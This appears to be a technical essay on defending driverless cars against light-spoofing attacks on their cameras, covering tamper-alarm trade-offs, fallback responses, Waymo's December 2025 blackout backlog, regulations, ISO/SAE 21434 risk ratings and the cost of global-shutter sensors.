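Longer runs give fewer false alarms but delay the response. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h and plans to brake at 4 metres per second squared. That rate appears as a threshold in a draft amendment to UN rules on automated driving, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. The car has to start braking 24 metres before the line. In the worst case, a false green appears at that moment and the car keeps its speed until the alarm goes off. The last column of the table shows how hard it must then brake to stop at the line.

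| Alarms required in a row | Delay | Time between false alarms, independent errors | Time between false alarms, errors that persist | Braking needed, in metres per second squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 7 seconds | 67 seconds | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 74 hours | 82 seconds | 4.2 |
| 15 | 0.5 seconds | Practically never | 5 minutes | 5.6 |
| 30 | 1 second | Practically never | 24 minutes | 9.4 |

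Braking at 9.4 metres per second squared is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, so on a wet road the car would end up in the junction.

An alarm that needs 15 frames would go off at about the time Yan and colleagues' simulated car started to act on a false colour. One that needs 30 frames would go off when their longest spoofs, which lasted just over a second, were nearly over.

The delay matters much less for a car already waiting at a red light, so an alarm rule that is too slow for an approaching car can still be fine for a stationary one. If the waiting car starts to move half a second into the attack and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it has travelled only 25 centimetres when the alarm goes off at one second.

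Requiring an unbroken run of alarms also makes the detector miss more attacks. If the version with 10 false alarms missed 1.8% of attacked frames, and the misses were independent, an attack would set off 30 alarms in a row only 58% of the time. Requiring, for example, 10 alarms in the last 15 frames would avoid most of that loss.

The car can use different rules for different decisions. A single alarm could be enough to stop it from accepting a new green light, while braking could require several alarms in a row. If a car at a red light waits for three green frames without an alarm before it moves, a false alarm delays it by a fraction of a second, which drivers behind wouldn't notice. Frequent false alarms are a problem mainly when each one makes the car brake.

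### Comparing the responses

Each possible response carries a different risk at a red light and at a green one.

| Response | Risk if the light is really red | Risk if the light is really green |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the frame | Little for a few frames, but a long attack leaves the car without a reading | The same |
| Hold the last trusted colour | Drives through if the light was green when last trusted | Waits if the light was red when last trusted |
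| Switch cameras | Accepts a false green if the attack reaches both cameras | Stops for a false red if the attack reaches both |
| Treat the light as unknown | Enters the junction if "unknown" means "dark" | Stops when other drivers expect it to go |
| Slow down | Crosses against the red, only more slowly | Holds up traffic |
| Stop at the line | None from the light itself | Traps the car, and another may hit it from behind |
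| Ask a remote operator | The operator may see the same false green and approve it | Waits for an answer |

Treating the light as unknown needs care. Many driving rules treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. That works in a power cut because every driver can see that the lights are off. But when an attacker has tampered with one car's camera, the signal still works for everyone else. If that car stops and then proceeds against a red light, it drives into the path of drivers who have a green light and no reason to expect it.

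Apollo uses the label "black" for both a lamp that is off and an uncertain result, so one could be treated as the other. A car with a tamper alarm needs a separate label for an untrusted signal, and that label should never trigger the four-way-stop rule.

Holding the last trusted colour works well if the car treats red and green differently. It can hold a red for as long as necessary, because the only downside is a longer wait. A green has to expire, but not immediately, because the light turns yellow before it turns red. In the United States yellow usually lasts at least 3 seconds, so a light that was green in the last trusted frame usually won't be red for another 3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car covers 42 metres in that time.

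If the alarm comes at once, a car less than 42 metres from the line can therefore reach it before the light turns red. A car more than 31 metres away can stop gently, allowing half a second to react and 24 metres to brake, so the car has at least one safe choice at any distance. If the alarm takes a second, only 2 seconds of the trusted green remain, and the car can continue only from within 28 metres. Between 28 and 31 metres, it can neither stop gently nor be sure of reaching the line in time. This is another reason for the vehicle to act on early alarms, at least by working out whether it can still stop or continue.

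This calculation depends on the last trusted colour being correct. If the detector missed the first frames of an attack, the car may have stored a false green. The software should store a colour only after several clean frames show the same one, and discard any colour stored just before an alarm.

These points favour a response in steps. At the first alarm, the car would ignore any new green signal, check its other cameras, and slow early if it still had room to stop. It would stop at the line only if the alarm lasted and no other evidence settled the colour. An attacker could still hold the car there, but only by keeping the laser on it. In much of the United States, a car that treats the light as red could also leave legally by turning right after stopping, if the way is clear.

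These steps help less against an attack that hides pedestrians or cars, because the danger extends beyond the traffic light. The car has to slow to a speed at which its remaining sensors can detect obstacles in time. It should brake gradually and pull out of the traffic lane if the alarm continues.

### When San Francisco's lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. The outage tested how a large driverless fleet copes without its usual signals, although it was not an attack and the cameras worked normally. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company's own account, says its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. A car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

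Those requests caused a backlog. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that a car waits until a remote worker handles its request, which is usually quick. The cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours of the power cut, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their normal level. Some cars then waited at dark junctions for answers. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

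Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says that ordinary congestion and other drivers, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how often the cars failed to handle a dark signal.

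The effects reached the emergency services. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative acknowledged at an earlier hearing that stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles in a "small number of instances".

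Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Asking for help after a tamper alarm can likewise be sensible for one car but fail when hundreds of cars do it at once. Suppose 829 cars each have a false alarm every 82 seconds, as in the earlier model, and each alarm leads to a 30-second remote check. The company would need about 300 people answering requests at all times.

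A laser usually affects one car at a time, so it would not cause such a surge by itself, but a faulty software update or low evening sun could set off false alarms throughout a fleet. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also notes that a power cut can take down the wireless link that remote help depends on. He noticed stalled robotaxis blocking one another, so some cars may have to be moved before others.

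Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as having a power cut. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city officials that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights during a regionwide outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it makes the cars less cautious. If an attacker made a working red light look dark inside a marked region, a car might treat it as a four-way stop. A tamper alarm should therefore override the regional setting.

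Cars can also fail by driving on when they should stop. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Police often direct traffic during a power cut, so a car that crosses junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out must also recognise an officer's signal to wait.

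### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report how it performs on the road, according to UN News (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, describes the fallback for systems that can hand control to a person. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

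How safe that state is depends on where the car stops. Smith has argued for years that the standard definition of a minimal risk condition, the older name for the same idea, needs a minimum requirement. In his view, a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify as able to operate without a person ready to take over. By that reasoning, stopping in the middle of a junction after a tamper alarm would not count as a proper fallback.

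California has addressed some of the problems that stopped driverless cars cause. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials can send electronic instructions to clear driverless cars from an area. These measures would help a city recover if an attack or a faulty detector forced many cars to stop.

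The UN reporting rules may miss many such stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), the engineering standards body's April comment on the draft rules, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. Unless the final text closed that gap, an attacker could repeatedly strand cars in junctions without manufacturers having to report those stops.

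## Whether the risk justifies new hardware

A sensor that cannot record colour stripes would avoid many of the problems with alarms. But carmakers would have to install it in every new car to stop an attack that has no publicly recorded use on a road. Some researchers consider the attack a severe and practical threat to the most common type of camera. The opposing argument is that an attacker has to get many things right and could cause harm more easily in other ways, such as covering a lens or damaging a sign.

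### A flaw that comes with the sensor

No software update can stop a rolling shutter from recording stripes. Kühr and colleagues call this kind of weakness a design flaw and warn that it also affects recognition software, which often has no protection against it. The flaw lasts as long as the car, and the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so a camera chosen today may have to withstand attacks developed in the late 2030s.

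Köhler and colleagues respond that the easier methods have drawbacks. Paint, bullets or brute force will disable a camera, but owners can mount it out of reach or fit a tamper sensor, and the camera may film the attacker. A blinding laser works from a distance, but simple checks detect it, and in bright surroundings it often spoils only the area around the beam. Mounting cameras out of reach suits surveillance systems better than cars, since anyone can walk up to a parked car. In moving traffic, though, a laser has a clear advantage over paint.

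The easier methods also have different effects from a false green light. If someone tapes over a lens, the car can recognise that the camera is blind. A missing stop sign endangers human drivers too, and they may report it. A false green light can send one car into a junction while everyone else sees a normal signal, and it leaves no damage for the police to find.

### What attackers have done so far

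People who attack driverless cars have so far preferred crude methods. Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* describes nearly two dozen attacks over two years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo began testing in 2017. In one, a man slashed the tyre of a self-driving van waiting at a junction. Fortune (2025) mentions fireworks thrown into cars and a man with a hatchet who chased robotaxis in San Francisco.

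The most recent case needed almost no skill. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver used his car to stop Waymo cars, boxed them in with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage. Police have counted about 30 such incidents since September, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

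A traffic cone can trap a car as well as a laser can, and it works on every model of car, so preventing unwanted stops is a weak reason to buy new sensors. The case for them depends on the risk from attackers who want to cause a collision.

Those attacks are hard to carry out. In roadside tests by Yan and colleagues, fewer than half of the attempts to turn red into green succeeded. For GhostStripe, Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker can light the sign, track the approaching car, find out the camera's specifications and obtain at least a working copy of the recognition software. The targeted version also needs physical access to the car. A dishonest garage could provide that access, but it could just as easily tamper with the brakes.

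### Lasers in traffic

Drivers sometimes shine lasers at other cars. AsiaOne's *Caught on camera* (2026) describes dashcam footage from a Singapore expressway in July 2026, in which another driver pointed a laser at the camera car several times, at one moment turning the whole picture green. The article also mentions a driver who was sentenced to two weeks in jail in 2021 for aiming a laser at another car. He had wanted the beam to bounce off its mirror into the other driver's eyes and force him to change lanes.

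In both cases a person was driving the targeted car. There appears to be no public record of anyone using a laser or flickering light to deceive a driver-assistance or self-driving camera in traffic. The closest examples are the series of Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles, whose lights were not meant to confuse cameras.

According to Stumpf, Waymo's clean record covers more than 270 million driverless miles, and the total is growing by 4 million a week. If Waymo had noticed and disclosed every attack, a count of zero would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one per 90 million miles. At the current mileage, attacks could still happen as often as once every five months on average.

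The condition is doubtful, however. Without a tamper detector, a successful spoof looks like an ordinary recognition error, and the company may never learn the cause. Attacks also don't occur at a steady rate, unlike failures from wear, and their number could jump if someone published a cheap kit that worked.

### How the industry's standard rates an attack

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, offers a more formal way to judge the threat. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains, a company identifies what needs protection, how an attacker could harm it and the possible attack paths. The company then rates impact from negligible to severe and feasibility from very low to high, and combines the two into a risk rating from 1 to 5. The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but gives three example methods.

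Kühr and colleagues applied the standard to published camera attacks in three steps:

1. They rated the impact on safety and on the vehicle's operation from 1 to 4. A rating of 4 means possible deaths or the loss of a core function. Attacks that produce a result of the attacker's choice rate higher.
2. They added up points for the expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and range that the attack needs. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility (4), 14 to 19 medium (3), 20 to 24 low (2), and anything above that very low (1).
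3. They combined the two ratings in a formula.

The traffic-light attack by Yan and colleagues gets 5 points for partial knowledge of the system, 7 for specially made equipment and 1 for a range of under 10 metres. A proficient attacker adds 3 points and an expert 6, for a total of 16 or 19. Feasibility is medium either way, and the impact is severe.

The printed formula contains a slip. It reads

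risk = round(impact × feasibility / 16) × 5, with a minimum of 1

For an impact of 4 and a feasibility of 3, the fraction is 12 / 16 = 0.75, which rounds to 1 and gives a risk of 5. The paper's own table gives 4. In fact, the printed version can only ever produce 1 or 5, because the rounded fraction is always 0 or 1. The multiplication belongs inside the rounding:

risk = round(5 × impact × feasibility / 16), with a minimum of 1

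The same example now gives 5 × 12 / 16 = 3.75, which rounds to 4. This version reproduces all 16 entries in the paper's risk matrix if halves round up. It also agrees with *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which gives a risk of 3 for moderate impact with high feasibility, major impact with medium feasibility, and severe impact with low feasibility.

### The ratings of rolling-shutter attacks

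Seven of the rated papers exploit a rolling shutter. Three are the papers by Köhler, Yan and Sayles, each with colleagues. Fang and colleagues (2024) attack lane detection, while Li and colleagues (2020), Chen and colleagues (2021), and Huang and Lin (2022) attack face recognition.

| Attack | Target | Impact × feasibility | Tested range | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayles and colleagues | Image classification | 4 × 3 | Under 0.5 metres | 4 |
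| Yan and colleagues | Traffic lights | 4 × 3 | Under 10 metres | 4 |
| Köhler and colleagues | Object detection | 3 × 4 | Under 10 metres | 4 |
| Fang and colleagues | Lane detection | 3 × 4 | Under 10 metres | 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Face recognition | 2 × 4 | Under 10 metres | 3 |
| Huang and Lin | Face recognition | 2 × 4 | Under 10 metres | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | Face recognition | 6 in total | Under 1 metre | 2 |

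Four attacks have a risk of 4. Two of them, by Sayles et al. and Yan et al., let the attacker choose a dangerous result but require some knowledge of the target. The other two, by Köhler et al. and Fang et al., require no such knowledge but give the attacker less control over the result. The face-recognition attacks rate lower mainly because their impact is smaller, presumably since misidentifying a face does not make a car crash.

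These ratings probably overstate how easy the attacks are on a road. The standard's "window of opportunity" concerns an attacker's access to the target, but Kühr and colleagues replaced it with the distance used in each attack's original experiment. The ratings therefore don't account for the difficulty of keeping a beam on a moving lens. An attack tested at less than half a metre gets the same final risk as one tested from several metres away. Kühr and colleagues also left out preparation time, which they thought poorly suited to attacks on hardware. Adding five points for preparation would reduce the traffic-light attack's feasibility to low and its risk to 3.

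GhostStripe is not in their list, but it is easy to score on the same scale. The untargeted version gets 16 points for partial knowledge, specially made equipment, a range of several metres and a proficient attacker, which means a risk of 3 or 4 depending on its impact. The targeted version requires contact with the car, and so a garage's help. Contact is worth 10 points instead of 1, which raises the total to 25 and lowers the risk to 1, even with a severe impact.

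The ratings may be too low for attacks that are hard to detect. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) points out that two attacks with the same impact and feasibility can get the same risk rating even if a vehicle's monitoring detects one far more often. Kühr and colleagues rate the risk at 4 for both the stripes that hide objects and a 2015 blinding attack that uses standard equipment, although blinding is far easier to detect.

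Even so, the ratings are a weak argument for a global shutter. Four of the listed attacks reach a risk of 5, and none of them depends on a rolling shutter. They use projected images, infrared light and, in one case, a laser aimed into an incandescent traffic light. When several attack paths lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the feasibility of the easiest one. A global shutter would prevent attackers from using stripes to make a red light look green, but they could still aim a laser into the lamp, so on these ratings the overall risk would stay at 5. That rating is high for an attack that has only worked indoors at walking pace.

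### What the rules ask of carmakers

Many countries, though not the United States, apply UN Regulation No. 155 when they approve new types of vehicle. It requires a cybersecurity management system. According to *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, the system has to cover development, production and the period afterwards, and the manufacturer must identify, assess and manage the risks. The regulation's annex of example threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. Pointing a laser at a camera also fits that description, but the regulation does not require a particular type of shutter.

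ISO/SAE 21434 gives carmakers a method for assessing risks but lets them decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain each one. A carmaker that retains a risk on the basis of an assumption has to record its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains, and may have to keep checking that the claim holds. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the standard also recommends a cybersecurity case, a documented argument that the component is secure.

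A carmaker can therefore keep its rolling shutters and still follow the standard if it can defend its reasons. The claim that nobody can hold a laser on a moving camera would be a poor reason, because Yan and colleagues usually managed it. A better reason would be that the car compares two cameras before it accepts a green light, which a test could confirm.

The June 2026 UN rules for driverless systems are just as general. A car that crosses a red light because of a laser would be hard to reconcile with their requirement of no unreasonable risk, but they don't specify whether the remedy should be a new sensor, better software or neither.

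### Why a secure cable carries false colours too

Some new vehicle cameras let the car's computer check that images arrived unaltered. The sensor and the computer share a secret key. For each frame, the sensor calculates a short code from the key and the pixel values, and the computer repeats the calculation. If someone has changed the pixels on the way, the two codes differ and the computer rejects the frame. elektroniknet's *Automotive Imaging Systems* describes a security framework for a widely used camera interface that protects the data from end to end, whatever network lies in between.

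A laser affects the colour values before the sensor calculates a code from them. If injected light changes a red lamp's values from 230, 60 and 40 to 230, 255 and 40, the sensor calculates a correct code from the false values, so it matches the computer's code. The match is good evidence that the values came from the right camera, but it doesn't show whether the light was genuine.

The check detects electromagnetic injection that corrupts the data after the sensor has calculated the code, but not injection that disturbs the pixel readings earlier. Detection only replaces a false picture with a missing one, so an attacker can still cause denial of service.

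Authentication is worth having against counterfeit cameras and intruders on the vehicle's network, but it defends against very few of the attacks in the risk table. Kühr and colleagues gave their lowest rating, 1, to the only attack on the link between camera and computer. That attack needed a team of experts, several pieces of specially made equipment and a distance of under 10 centimetres.

### Who would pay, and when

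Köhler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that adding the memory for a global shutter to a CMOS sensor is "often not economically viable". Guo and colleagues also cite cost, but neither group gives a price, and there seems to be no public figure for how much a global shutter would add to the cost of a front-facing vehicle camera. The 2021 remark is also dated, because global-shutter sensors are now sold for cameras inside the cabin.

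Kühr and colleagues sort imaging improvements by effort into minor software updates, major software updates, new hardware and changes to infrastructure. They found that sensor improvements usually fall into the higher-effort categories. The table sorts the defences against false light in a similar way, with rough estimates of how long each would take.

| Change | Who pays first | How soon | What it mainly helps against |
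|---|---|---|---|
| Software that compares cameras or detects stripes | Carmaker | Months, in cars with enough computing power | Stripes in one camera |
| New image processing, such as checks on HDR exposures or covered pixels | Chip maker and carmaker | One to three years | Pulsed light against HDR, interference |
| Global-shutter sensor | Carmaker, then the buyer | Three to five years, in new cars only | Stripes in any part of the image |
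| Sensor with random row order | Sensor maker | Longer, since no product exists | Solid stripes |
| LED traffic lights and signals that broadcast their colour | City or road authority | Ten years or more for a whole network | Lasers in old lamps, false colours in any camera |

Without a real price, we can only work out the break-even point. Suppose a global shutter adds $10 to the cost of a car, or $10 million for a million cars. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so preventing a single death over the lifetime of those cars would justify the cost. At $100 per car, the change would have to prevent about seven deaths.

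Those sums hold only if the new sensor is otherwise just as good. Most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark. If extra noise made the camera even slightly worse at detecting people at night, the change could cause more deaths than it prevented, because drivers encounter pedestrians every night but may never face a laser attack.

Robotaxis are a better place to introduce the hardware than private cars. They have no driver to overrule a false green light, one company pays for both the sensors and the crashes, and their fleets are small. At $100 per car, equipping a fleet of 5,000 would cost $500,000.

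### Evidence that could settle it

The most useful missing evidence would come from testing a whole car. *SoK*, the 2025 review of sensor attacks, identifies the path from a sensor error to physical harm as a major gap in the research. A test on a closed track could use a current production car at 30 to 50 km/h, with the attacker outside it, and count how often the car crosses the stop line on a red light. If it never did so in 50 attempts, the true rate would probably be below 6% under those conditions. A few crossings would make the threat much harder to dismiss. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) provides a threat model of the complete vision system that could help testers choose what to include.

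The testers should then repeat the attacks with software that compares the car's cameras and reads each lamp separately. If the software stopped nearly all the attacks, there would be little reason to pay for a new sensor. If the attacks still worked, a sensor maker could mount a global-shutter and a rolling-shutter camera of the same generation side by side, then publish their prices and how many pedestrians each one misses at night.

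Only fleets can measure how often anyone tries such an attack. An operator could run a stripe detector that records suspicious frames without affecting the car, and have staff review the recordings. A year of this across thousands of cars would give the false alarm rate on real roads and the first count of genuine attempts. A count of zero would be better evidence that attacks are rare than it is today, when no one is looking for them.
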